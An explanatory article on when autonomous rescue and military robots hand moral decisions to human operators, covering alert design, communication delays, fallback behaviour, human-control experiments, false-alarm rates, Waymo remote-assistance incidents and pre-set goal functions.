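Team design patterns are reusable descriptions of how people and machines share a recurring task. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) applies them to moral decisions, with surgical robots and surveillance drones as examples. In their work on military teams, van Diggelen and colleagues describe a pattern in which a drone surveys an area while a person watches for moral problems. If civilians come into view, the person takes over and decides whether the drone should stay low to search thoroughly or climb to protect their privacy.

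In another pattern, the machine recognises that a situation is morally sensitive and a person decides what to do. This is essentially the arrangement in the German white paper. Van Diggelen and colleagues call it a light form of moral agency, but left it out of their trial, in which eight soldiers worked with simulated robots in virtual reality. Several soldiers said that human control mattered to them, but not if it meant approving many of the robots' actions. A design that sends only a few important reports would suit them better than one that asks for permission at every step.

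These patterns work only if the person taking over is available and knows what is going on. Otherwise the handover creates what researchers call a moral crumple zone, in which the person takes the blame for a failure they had no real chance to prevent.

Teams can set the rules for reports before a mission. Webb and Hunt propose writing them into the operating concept, a document that sets out how people and robots will work together. It would specify when a robot has to signal uncertainty or flag a "morally fraught situation", what information it sends, and what conditions change its level of autonomy. For example, an unreliable drone near civilians would have to hand back control, while a slow rover mapping an empty building could work alone. The document would also state who is responsible for what, from users and commanders to technicians and manufacturers.

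Emergency teams often form on the spot and use robots that some members have never seen. Webb and Hunt therefore suggest standard arrangements for whole fields such as the emergency services. A firefighter from a neighbouring town would then know what an alert from any brigade's robot means.

### A message about two casualties

Suppose Robot 3 finds two unconscious people at 14:03. As in the earlier example, carrying one of them to safety takes four minutes and the return trip three, and smoke will probably make the room deadly after six minutes. The robot could send this message to incident command:

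| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Two people need carrying and Robot 3 can take only one. Who goes first? |
| Place | Second floor, room 2.14 |
| Seen | Person A is by the door, person B by the window. Neither moves or answers. |
| Certainty | Two people: almost certain. A breathing: likely. B breathing: not known, smoke blocks the view. |
| Time | The room will probably be deadly at 14:09, possibly at 14:07. Robot 3 cannot be back before 14:10. |
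| Options | Take A first. Take B first. Send a crew or another robot for the second person. |
| Answer needed by | 14:05:30 |
| If no answer comes | Robot 3 takes A, who is nearer the exit, as incident command instructed before the mission. |

The message opens with the decision, so that a commander who reads only one line doesn't mistake it for a routine request for transport. It gives clock times because a phrase like "in four minutes" becomes wrong if the message is delayed. Under "Certainty", it distinguishes "not known" from "not breathing", because a commander who confused the two might give up on someone who is alive.

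The last option is something only other people can do. Robots tend to list their own possible actions, but incident command may be able to save both casualties with resources the robot doesn't know about. The last line matters because it lets the commander accept the default without replying.

To protect the casualties' privacy, the message contains no picture, though a doctor could ask for one. It also contains no recommendation, because a hurried commander might just accept it, even though it would save time. Engineers could instead add reasons, such as how much each feature contributed to the robot's moral score or what each option might lead to. Verhagen and colleagues tested both on people. But Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, warns that displays meant to explain an AI system make the interaction more complex, which can weaken human control.

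### Under water, in space and behind concrete

Sea water absorbs radio waves within metres or less, so underwater robots mostly communicate by sound. According to *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026), acoustic links can span tens of kilometres but typically carry only 1 to 10 kilobits per second. Sound travels through water at about 1.5 kilometres per second, so a signal takes about four seconds to cover six kilometres.

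Small modems can be much slower. The underwater vehicles in *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (2025) can send 30 bytes every four seconds. At that rate, the message about the two casualties, a little over 600 bytes of text, would take nearly 90 seconds. A 100-kilobyte photograph would take about three hours and forty minutes, compared with 80 seconds at 10 kilobits per second.

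*Semantic Communication for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) recommends sending what is relevant to the task instead of as much data as possible. If the robot and the recipient have the same codebook, the robot could report a motionless diver in 14 bytes, which fit into a single transmission. It could use one byte for the type of problem, six for the position, three for the number and condition of the people, three for the deadline and one for its default action. But the robot would have to use words to describe a problem that isn't in the codebook, so the most unusual reports would take the longest to send.

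The robot can also move to where the connection is better. High-frequency sound carries hundreds of kilobits per second over up to a few hundred metres (*State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean*, 2024), so a robot that approaches its ship could send pictures. A cable is faster, and *Towards Real-Time Interpolation for Enhanced AUV Deep Sea Mapping* (2025) lists one that carries 10 gigabits per second, but only over 100 metres. Robots that work close together may also be able to use the magnetic links proposed in *MI-ISAC* (2026), which have almost no delay at short range.

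In space, distance is the main problem. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are. Mars rovers send most of their data through orbiters that pass overhead for only minutes at a time, so a report may wait hours for the next pass.

Radio is fast, but it can fail inside buildings. A thick concrete wall can easily weaken a signal by 15 decibels, which leaves about 3% of its power, and three such walls leave about one part in 30,000. Robots can place small relay stations along their route or pull a cable behind them, but cables can snag. In October 2011, operators had to leave a robot called Quince in a damaged reactor building at Fukushima after its communication cable failed.

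Contact can also be patchy. If 30% of transmissions get lost, a question and its answer both arrive only 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Sending each message three times raises this to about 95%, provided that the losses are independent. Behind a concrete wall they usually aren't, and all three copies may get lost together. Repeated reports should carry the same number so that incident command doesn't count the same casualty more than once.

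### Fitting a handover into the time available

A handover can prevent harm only if every step fits into the time that remains:

detection + sending + understanding + deciding + return + action ≤ time until harm

When the robot finds a casualty in the burning room, 360 seconds remain. Getting the casualty onto the stretcher and out of the room takes 90 seconds, so an answer has to reach the robot within the first 270. The table compares different connections against this limit, assuming that the robot needs 20 seconds to recognise the problem and that a person needs 60 seconds to understand it and another 60 to decide.

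| Connection | Sending | Return | Total, with 20 s for detection and 120 s for the person | Within 270 s? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, good radio contact | 1 s | 1 s | 142 s | Yes |
| Building, robot drives 90 s to regain contact and 90 s back | 91 s | 91 s | 322 s | No |
| Seabed at 6 km, one coded transmission each way | 8 s | 8 s | 156 s | Yes |
| Moon | 1.3 s | 1.3 s | 143 s | Yes |
| Mars at its closest | 182 s | 182 s | 504 s | No |

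With good contact, the person takes 120 of the 142 seconds. A faster radio would save almost nothing, but a commander who already knows the floor plan and the brigade's criteria might need only 60 seconds. In the second row, that would cut the total to 262 seconds, just short enough for the answer to arrive in time.

The time until harm is an estimate. If the smoke could become deadly after four minutes instead of six, the answer has to arrive within 150 seconds. The 14:05:30 deadline in the message is based on this shorter time and leaves a margin of only eight seconds. A robot that used the more likely estimate of six minutes would wait up to two minutes longer, and both casualties might die in that time.

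Robots can give people more time to respond by reporting earlier. If Robot 3 hears two voices behind a door, it can send a provisional alert before it goes in, so that someone at incident command is already looking at the floor plan when the full message arrives. This will cause more false alarms, because some of the voices will come from a television. In other cases, such as when a car is about to cross a stop line, no alert can come early enough for a person to respond.

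### What the robot does while it waits

The Andersons would not let machines decide questions on which ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim reply that not making a choice is itself a choice. A robot that has handed a decision to a person still does something while it waits for an answer, even if it only stands still, so engineers have to design this fallback behaviour as carefully as the alert.

| Fallback state | When it works | When it can do harm |
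|---|---|---|
| Stop on the spot | Waiting costs little, as at the edge of a closed zone | The robot blocks a stairwell, or the casualties run out of time |
| Return to the last place with good contact | The way back is short | The robot leaves someone alone who needs its light or loudspeaker |
| Surface or return to base | An underwater robot loses contact during an inspection | The robot loses track of a diver it has just found |
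| Continue with undisputed parts of the task | Other rooms still need searching | The robot is too far away when the answer comes |
| Follow an instruction from before the mission | The deadline passes without an answer | The instruction doesn't fit the situation |

Stopping is simple and easy to test, but in the two-casualty case the robot can use the time before the deadline for actions that help whatever the answer is. It can lower the stretcher between the two people, check whether B is breathing and send an update. It should avoid actions that are hard to undo, such as lifting one of them.

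A late answer can also do harm. Suppose incident command replies "B first" at 14:06, when A is already on the stretcher. If the robot puts A down and turns to B, it may save neither, like Winfield's robot, which switched between two "people" and reached both too late. Answers therefore need an expiry time, in this case 14:05:30. After that, the commander's screen should show that the robot has started to carry A, and changing the plan should require a new order with an estimate of the harm the change would cause.

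The return channel also limits what people can tell the robot. In the underwater fleet described above, the operator can currently send only an abort command, although the developers plan to add others, such as surfacing and loitering. A robot with this link could send a detailed question about a diver, but the operator could respond only by aborting the mission.

A robot's silence also affects the people nearby. Webb and Hunt describe an experiment in which 22 participants each searched a room with two robots while the researchers deliberately interrupted communication. "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead," one participant said. Participants found an unresponsive robot more frustrating when it was close by. A robot that is waiting for incident command should show this with a light or an announcement, so that a casualty doesn't think it is broken and try to crawl out through the smoke.

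### The record for later review

In 2017, Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on aircraft flight recorders. It would continuously record what the robot senses, its internal state and its decisions, so that investigators could find out why an accident happened. The responsibility advisor's log covers only the moments when people overrule the machine.

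To judge a handover, investigators need a record of what the robot detected, what it sent, when the message appeared on the operator's screen, what the operator answered and what the robot then did. The robot's and operator's clocks have to agree, which is difficult under water because the signal delay varies with distance. The record should also include situations that the robot considered and decided not to report, because a log of alerts alone would not show the problems it missed.

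Such a record needs little storage. Logging one kilobyte of decisions and measurements per second produces about 29 megabytes over an eight-hour mission, while video at 4 megabits per second produces 14.4 gigabytes. The robot could send the smaller file to the control room during the mission, in case the fire destroys the original. The video is harder to protect. Brigades will also need rules on who may watch it and when to delete it.

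After the mission, Webb and Hunt would use the logs to simulate what would have happened if the team had acted differently. Comparing events with the operating concept would help reviewers tell whether the cause was a technical fault, a person who stepped outside their role, or a gap in the document itself. The log also has to show how much time the person had to decide. If a commander chose badly with two minutes to think, the brigade may need better training, but nobody could reasonably blame the commander if the message appeared ten seconds before the deadline.

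## Do people decide better when the robot hands them the problem?

A handover is worthwhile if the person makes a better decision than the robot would, or at least one that somebody can knowingly take responsibility for. Most researchers have measured how much control people have over such decisions, because that is easier to measure than whether a decision was morally good. They ran their experiments in simulations, mostly with people who were not rescuers. Driverless taxis, which refer uncertain situations to remote staff for help, provide some evidence from real streets.

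### Two robots in a simulated fire

The largest of these experiments used the two firefighting robots that score how much is morally at stake. Verhagen and colleagues recruited 72 people from their university and personal contacts, 51 of them aged 25 to 34. Each person worked with both robots, for up to 15 minutes each. One robot handed over about 71% of the decisions and the other about 19%, but participants could overrule either robot's choice of who decides.

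Each participant saw the messages in only one of three versions. The basic version described the situation and the options, gave the moral score and stated who would decide. The second added how much each feature of the fire had contributed to the score. The third instead added the possible good and bad consequences of each option, which the researchers had written beforehand.

| Average result | Robot that handed over 71% | Robot that handed over 19% |
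|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's morality (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
| Trust in the robot's ability (0 to 7) | 5.92 | 5.65 |
| Measured human control (0 to 100%) | 50.6% | 46.9% |

The differences in moral trust and control were statistically significant, but the difference in trust in the robot's ability was not. People also agreed more with the robot that involved them more, and overruled it less often.

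The control score combines five values between 0 and 1: how far participants felt in control (a), how much they knew about the situation (b), how well they understood the robot (c), how correctly they used their power to overrule it (d), and how they saw their own moral responsibility (e). The score is the lowest of the five:

control = min(a, b, c, d, e)

Someone who reaches 0.9 on four of them but only 0.4 for understanding the robot therefore gets 0.4. This measure is strict but sensible, because a person who feels responsible for a machine they don't understand has little real control over it. Understanding the robot was the lowest value in 39% of cases, more often than any other.

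The robot that handed over more decisions had an advantage of less than four percentage points, and some of that may come from how the researchers calculated the score. They assumed that a person should make every decision with a moral score of 4.2 or more. The 71% robot already handed over all of these, so participants who accepted its choices got full marks for (d). The other robot kept every decision up to 5.0, and participants lost marks whenever they let it keep one between 4.2 and 5.0. For that robot, (d) was the lowest value in 19% of cases, compared with 1% for the 71% robot.

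Only 38 of the 72 participants noticed that the robots behaved differently, although one robot made less than a third of the decisions itself and the other made more than four-fifths. Of those who noticed, 22 preferred the robot that involved them more, 11 preferred the other and 5 had no preference. An operator might easily miss a similar change in a rescue robot's threshold after an update, so the robot should announce it.

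### When people step in

If a robot wrongly keeps a decision, the operator is the last safeguard, but in this experiment operators usually didn't step in. Participants took over, on average, only 27% of the decisions that the more independent robot kept despite a score of at least 4.2, though this varied widely from person to person. In interviews, those who had not intervened mostly said that they trusted the robots and found them competent, predictable and ethical.

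Participants who saw descriptions of what might happen under each option took over more decisions than those in the other two groups. With the more independent robot, they also did so more often as the moral score rose above 4.1, while the rate in the other groups stayed flat. One participant who saw the consequences explained that "an agent should not make highly sensitive decisions". But the overall effect was small, and describing the consequences didn't raise the control score. Participants who saw them made better use of their power to overrule the robot, but a low feeling of being in control more often held their score down. Taking on more decisions probably left them with less of an overview.

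*Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* reports an earlier online discussion in which the same researchers asked five experts from engineering, law, human factors and computer science how to measure control. Two of the experts said the most important measure is how often the operator steps in when the robot has wrongly kept a moral decision. They were much less concerned about unnecessary interventions. By this standard, the 27% is a poor result, although the figure depends on setting the threshold at 4.2.

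All five experts agreed that a robot is not properly under human control if its operator fails to intervene because of overload. One said that such an operator's capacity is "lower than their responsibility". Unnecessary interventions are therefore harder to dismiss, even if they do no harm to the decision in question, because each one uses attention the operator may need for another robot a moment later.

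### Too many patients and too few beds

Hospital triage in a crisis resembles the rescue example, with beds in place of the stretcher. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, built a simulated emergency unit for a pandemic and had seven health professionals send patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Each professional first treated 16 patients alone, then worked through three more rounds with a software agent:

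- in one, the agent gave advice and the professional decided;
- in another, the agent proposed which patients each of them should handle, and the professional could change this;
- in the last, the agent decided everything, using answers that the professional had given about their values.

The round in which the agent proposed a division of patients comes closest to the German white paper. If two patients had equal scores and only one bed was free, the agent passed both to the professional. The participants liked being able to overrule the agent, and the work seemed to go faster. But most struggled to keep an overview. They felt they had to watch the agent's patients as well as their own, because the agent might fill the bed they were about to use. A rescue operator would have the same problem if one robot took the only free stretcher while the operator was deciding about casualties another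 robot had found. An alert should therefore include the current state of any resources the robots share.

Hardly anyone read the agent's explanations during the task, although the professionals found them useful afterwards. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients," one said about the round in which the agent decided everything. Several suggested pictures instead of text. Their trust in the agent may also have made the explanations seem unnecessary, which is a problem because they were partly meant to prevent too much trust.

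Many of the professionals changed their decision when the advice differed from their own opinion, because they assumed it reflected what doctors generally do. "All those other doctors probably know best," one said. But the researchers had derived the advice from the choices of ten people with no medical expertise. This supports leaving a recommendation out of the robot's message, at least when the person has only a minute or two to answer.

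*Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues, 2025) used a similar simulation to compare how well people decided. Its 21 participants had no medical background. A medical expert judged in advance which decisions would comply with the ethical guidelines, and a simple model of each patient's health calculated who would survive. Unlike in the earlier study, participants chose which patients to give to the agent, so the experiment tested delegation by a person rather than an alert from a machine.

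| Arrangement | Compliance with the guidelines | Simulated survival |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Lower than with advice or divided work |
| Agent advises, person decides | Second highest | Among the two highest |
| Person and agent divide the patients | Highest | Among the two highest |
| Agent decides everything | Not significantly different from person alone | Lower than with advice or divided work |

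Only 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines, largely because there were often no beds left. The results suggest that people and software together can do better than either alone. The comparison with the person alone is weak, though, because everyone did that round first and may have improved with practice in later rounds. The other three rounds came in random order, so the comparison between them is more reliable. It supports keeping a person involved rather than leaving everything to this particular agent, which followed fairly simple rules.

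### Better by what standard?

Whether people follow guidelines is an imperfect measure of how well they decide. Some of Van den Bosch and colleagues' participants sent a severely ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward, although the guidelines called for intensive care, because they expected even sicker patients to arrive and wanted to keep a bed free. This breached the guidelines once but helped them avoid more breaches later. Many people would call it good judgement, while others would object to risking the first patient's life for someone who might never arrive.

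The researchers also tested whether participants followed their moral values. Before the assisted rounds, they asked participants whether factors such as age or profession should affect who gets a bed. The answers had no measurable relation to their later decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire was unsuitable, since answering abstract questions doesn't evoke the emotions of a real choice. Whatever the reason, a robot programmed with such answers might not act as its operator would.

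People's feelings are no better a guide. Participants rated their control about equally in all four rounds, including the one in which the agent made every decision, but they felt less moral strain in that round. An operator's calm could therefore mean that the robot is handling hard choices well, or that the operator has stopped thinking about them.

In the firefighting experiment, most participants rescued every victim with both robots, and the amount of human involvement made no difference to the number rescued. The researchers had deliberately made the task achievable. The simulated firefighters always turned back when conditions were too dangerous, so a reckless order couldn't kill them. Such an experiment can show whether people want to decide and whether they notice when they should, but it can hardly distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

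More realistic outcomes would not be enough on their own to show whether people had meaningful control. One expert in the focus group pointed out that "a system can be under meaningful human control and show very questionable outcomes". A commander may understand everything, have enough time and still choose badly. The experts thought that outcomes across many situations could give indirect evidence of control, but that a single good or bad result could mislead.

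None of these studies establishes whether people make morally better decisions when a machine hands them the problem, or how trained crews behave in real danger. The seven health professionals were the participants most like such crews, but they sat at a computer, and the researchers mainly recorded their opinions. An experienced incident commander would know the criteria for setting priorities and might decide faster than a student, but would also have to cope with noise, exhaustion and fear for colleagues inside the building.

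### Why most alarms could be false

In all these experiments, people received only problems that really needed a decision. A detection component in the field would also send false alarms, which could easily outnumber the real ones, as with the collision monitor discussed earlier.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 1 moment in 1,000 is ethically or legally problematic. The detector catches 95% of these moments and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 moments, 100 are problematic and 99,900 are not, so there are

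0.95 × 100 = 95 real alarms

0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false alarms

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 1 in 22. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Real alarms | False alarms | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | 1,998 | 1 in 22 |
| Detector catches every problem | 100 | 1,998 | 1 in 21 |
| Detector wrongly flags 0.1% instead of 2% | 95 | 100 | About 1 in 2 |
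| 1 moment in 10,000 is problematic | 9.5 | 2,000 | About 1 in 210 |
| 1 moment in 50 is problematic | 1,900 | 1,960 | About 1 in 2 |

Reducing false alarms greatly increases the share of alarms that are real, whereas catching the last few missed problems barely affects it. How often moral problems arise on a mission matters just as much. The same detector could be useful in a burning building full of casualties but almost useless on a robot that inspects turbine foundations, where such problems hardly ever arise.

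The number of alarms also limits how many robots one person can supervise. If the detector in the original example checks the situation every ten seconds, it raises an alarm about every eight minutes. Six robots would together raise one about every 80 seconds. An operator who needs two minutes to understand each alarm and decide what to do would fall further and further behind, mostly because of false alarms.

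People tend to adapt to unreliable alarms by ignoring many of them. In an experiment published in 1995, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton gave people a demanding task and alarms of varying reliability. Most participants responded to roughly the share of alarms that they expected to be real. Those alarms were much more reliable than the ones in this example. But if an operator behaved the same way and answered 1 alarm in 22 at random, about 4 of every 100 real problems would get a response, even though the detector catches 95.

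False alarms don't always make people ignore real ones. In 2009, Christopher Wickens and colleagues studied collision warnings at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half were false, yet they found no sign that this made controllers ignore the real ones. Controllers already watch the aircraft on their screens, so they can often judge a warning at a glance. A robot operator who looks at the camera only after an alarm has to work out what is happening first, and is probably more tempted to ignore the alarm.

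A second check could filter the alarms before they reach anyone. If it let through 95% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 90 real and 100 false alarms would remain in the original example. Almost half the alarms would be real, but the robot would fail to report about ten problems instead of five. This calculation assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently. If both rely on the same camera in thick smoke, they will often make the same mistake, and the second check will help much less.

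### A wrong answer in Austin

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety, told Fortune (2025) that developers generally program the cars to stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. Most of the cars' questions concern facts rather than moral choices, but they already call for human help much as the white paper proposes for rescue robots.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car without passengers stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote employee in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The employee replied "No". The car then drove past the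 bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash.

The car had stopped in time and asked the right question. It would have obeyed the law by staying where it was, so the employee's answer made things worse. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause or explained why the employee gave that answer. One possibility is that the scene looked normal because four human drivers had passed the bus between the car's stop and the reply.

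Engineers could make such a mistake less likely by having the car ask for confirmation of a "no" whenever its own cameras still detect flashing red lights. The car could act on a "yes" immediately, because a wrong "yes" only makes it wait a little longer, whereas after a wrong "no" a child may be crossing in front of it. A rescue robot could also ask for confirmation when someone tells it that a motionless person is dead or that a closed zone is safe. Asking again takes time, which matters in a fire, so it makes sense only where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

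Wrong human answers don't explain all the school bus incidents. Texas officials had reported at least 19 illegal passes by the time Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 (The Star, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, 2026). Waymo had found a software fault that could make a car slow down or stop for a bus and then continue (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The January incident came after the software update. On November 9, 2026, the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

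One wrong answer is also weak evidence of how often remote staff are wrong. To calculate an error rate, researchers would need to know how many such questions staff answer and how many they answer correctly. To judge whether staff reduce mistakes overall, researchers would also need to know what the cars would have done without help, because staff who are sometimes wrong might still prevent more mistakes than they cause.

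### Too many questions in San Francisco

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars waited at intersections for an answer and added to the congestion.

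At a city hearing in March 2026, officials cited 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Just over 800 cars had entered the affected area, so some stopped more than once. The Voice of San Francisco, a local news outlet, reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, based in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. The company declined to give the ratio of remote staff to cars.

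SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold.

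Koopman called this an "operational management failure" and saw no sign that the cars' software had failed. It is reasonable for one car to stop and ask for help at a dark intersection, but when hundreds do it at once, they can block the streets and overload the staff who help them. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. An assistant who deals with each car separately could easily miss that.

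A backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten assistants each need one minute to answer a question from a car, so together they can answer ten a minute. On a normal day they receive four a minute and nobody waits long. If a power cut raises this to 15, the queue grows by five every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new question is answered about half an hour after it arrives. The average workload over the year would not show this backlog.

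Rescue robots are likely to face the same pattern, because one event can cause problems for all of them. Suppose part of a building collapses and six robots call the same operator at once. If each call takes two minutes, the last robot gets its answer after 12 minutes. In the earlier example, smoke made the room deadly after six minutes. A brigade that bases its number of operators on how many alarms a typical mission produces would have too few when many robots call at once.

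The order in which the operator answers calls matters too. If the operator takes them as they arrive, a question about filming may come before one about two unconscious people. If every report includes a deadline, software can sort the queue by urgency. Waymo told the hearing it had introduced a way to prioritise problems, though this alone would not have solved the staff shortage that evening.

The company can now tell all its cars about a regional power cut, so they don't need to send a question at each dark traffic light. This works because hundreds of cars were sending nearly the same question, and one answer suited almost all of them. If six rescue robots each found two casualties, their questions would look just as similar, but the answers could differ from room to room.

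## Should hard choices be handed over during the mission or settled before it?

If too many robots ask for help at once, a fire brigade can hire more operators or settle some of the questions before the robots leave. Beyerer and co-authors want a person to make the decision once the problem appears. Elands, Huizing and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO argued in 2019 that people should make such choices in advance and give them to the machine in mathematical form. They wrote about military missions, but much of their reasoning also applies to firefighting.

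The two positions are closer than they sound. In the white paper, incident command applies criteria that exist before the mission, so people do part of the moral thinking in advance there too. In TNO's design, a commander can still stop the machine. The main difference is who applies the criteria to the facts, a program or a commander with a minute or two to think.

Elands and colleagues favour the program because people judge badly under time pressure. Rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may use force, often need further interpretation in the field, sometimes very quickly. The researchers think the legislature should do this moral work. They want a machine to decide as qualified people would if they had enough time and information.

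### Adding up goals

A goal function combines several goals into one number. For an automated car, the goals might be travel time, comfort, environmental impact and road safety. In its simplest form, the function for an option a is

U(a) = w₁g₁(a) + w₂g₂(a) + … + wₙgₙ(a)

where each g is how well the option meets a goal and each w is the weight of that goal. In TNO's scheme, the legislature sets the ethical and legal goals for all missions. The government and military leaders add the strategic goals and constraints for a particular mission, and the commander turns all of this into the final function. The machine predicts the results of its options, selects the one with the highest total and explains it to the commander, who can approve or veto it. The machine must never change the function itself.

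Suppose a rescue robot finds two casualties and can carry only one. Person A will probably survive if rescued. Person B is more badly injured and may die even if rescued. The brigade has two goals, to save the person most likely to survive and to help the worst injured first. The robot scores each option from 0 to 10.

| Option | Likely survival | Help for the worst injured | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.5 and 0.5 |
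|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry A first | 9 | 2 | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Carry B first | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 7.0 |

With the first pair of weights the robot takes A, and with the second it takes B. If w is the weight of survival, the totals are equal when

9w + 2(1 − w) = 5w + 9(1 − w)

which gives w = 7/11, or about 0.64. A committee that hesitates between 0.6 and 0.7 may not realise that it is choosing between these two people. Elands and colleagues suggest that commanders question the system about hypothetical scenarios before a mission, which would bring such consequences to light.

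The weights also don't determine how the robot should treat risk. Suppose a stronger robot could either carry one person out and be certain to save them, or drag both out together with a 60% chance of saving both and a 40% chance of losing both. Dragging both out saves 1.2 lives on average, so a robot that maximises the average would try it, while one that guards against the worst case would carry one person. Elands and colleagues mention both methods, and somebody has to choose between them as deliberately as they choose the weights.

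### Prohibitions that no weight can offset

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one goal can offset any loss on another, as in Hooker and Kim's fraud example. Elands and colleagues also consider adding hard-coded rules as a "red line". *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives this mixed design a formal basis: an agent maximises benefit only among the actions that satisfy all its other ethical principles. In the notation used earlier for breaches of norms, the robot chooses

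the option a with the highest U(a), among all a with V(a) = ∅

A red line can rule out the best result. If the only route that would save both casualties crosses a closed zone, the robot won't take it, even if the gas has cleared. Elands and colleagues accept the risk of worse solutions because fixed rules will help people trust the machine more and understand its behaviour faster.

The mixed design also suits a robot that reports to people. Under the earlier five-minute rule, the rescue example leaves no permitted option, so the robot has nothing to maximise and can call someone. Replacing the sum with another formula wouldn't remove the need for that call. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* mentions choosing the option under which the worst-off person does best, in the spirit of the philosopher John Rawls. With two casualties and one stretcher, the worst-off person dies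 either way, so the options tie.

### Instructions modelled on a patient's

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a written advance control directive instead of a single formula. The directive would govern a machine while nobody can reach it or react fast enough. It resembles the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to tell doctors which treatments, such as tube feeding, they would refuse once they can no longer decide for themselves. The commander first works through many scenarios in simulation with legal, technical and operational experts. The simulation slows down decisions that a machine makes in an instant and speeds up missions that take weeks, so that people can follow both.

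One of Devitt's less controversial examples is a set of rules for robots that search tunnels for trapped miners. The table lists the nine suggested parts of a directive, with invented entries for such a robot.

| Part of the directive | Entry for a mine rescue robot |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and weaknesses | Carries one person; battery lasts three hours |
| Conditions of use | Dry tunnels with methane below a set limit |
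| Authorised missions | Searching, delivering supplies and carrying people, but no digging |
| Legal framework | Mine safety and data protection law |
| Commander's goals, values and attitude to risk | Save as many people as possible; risk the robot but never a rescuer |
| Lines of responsibility | The manufacturer answers for navigation, the commander for the order of rescue |
| Safety procedures | Retreat if the roof moves |
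| Damage and recovery | Park a failing robot where it doesn't block the tunnel |
| Records | Log every person found and every choice between people |

Devitt acknowledges that the medical model has a poor record, with plenty of evidence that advance care directives fail to achieve what matters to patients, because illnesses change quickly and few conversations go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. The second point is also a drawback, since people can escape an instruction that no longer fits by changing their minds. Devitt's own military example supports this worry. In the Falklands War, a detailed plan in fixed phases nearly led to disaster for British forces at Goose Green.

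The analogy is also weak because a patient decides about their own body, whereas a commander decides about other people's. Devitt considers a related objection, that commanders who sign such a directive risk nothing themselves, and answers that they risk legal responsibility and lasting moral distress. Those risks may make commanders careful, but they don't mean that the casualties consented.

### How TNO's position changed

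Four years after the article on goal functions, TNO proposed a larger role for people during the mission. Elands, Heijnen and Werkhoven (2023), in *Operationalization of meaningful human control for military AI*, write that in many situations it may be best for a person to decide while the mission is under way. Where this is unrealistic, as when more missiles arrive at once than people can deal with, they would settle decisions beforehand, which they call "human-before-the-loop". They also describe every moral model as an approximation and accept that simple rules may be enough for a predictable machine. Only Elands worked on both papers, so the change may partly reflect the different co-authors.

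Their scenario shows a handover in the opposite direction, from a person to a machine. A UN commander is defending a compound against small drones armed with grenades while refugees approach on foot. She uses pictures from her own drone to avoid shooting down attacking drones above the refugees. When she loses the pictures, she can keep firing, cease fire or switch the defence system to automatic. The system is less accurate than a skilled operator, but she chooses automatic because it still receives her drone's data and its designers built it not to attack drones above people.

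Then refugees report that rocket artillery is gathering in the village. Elands and colleagues say the operator must take over if the goal function and the machine's model of the world don't cover such a development. But someone first has to notice that the function no longer fits, and this commander has just lost her view of the area. So even when people settle choices in advance, the machine still needs a detection component to recognise when it is in a situation they didn't plan for.

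### Two casualties, with and without a link

The next table applies each approach to the rescue example, using the weights 0.7 and 0.3 for the goal function.

| Approach | Good link | No link |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides during the mission | Incident command chooses, and may find a way to save both | Nobody answers, so the robot needs a fallback |
| Weighted goals | The robot proposes A, and the commander can veto this | The robot takes A |
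| Advance control directive | The commander decides, because the directive is for times when nobody can intervene | The robot follows the order of rescue in the directive, if there is one |
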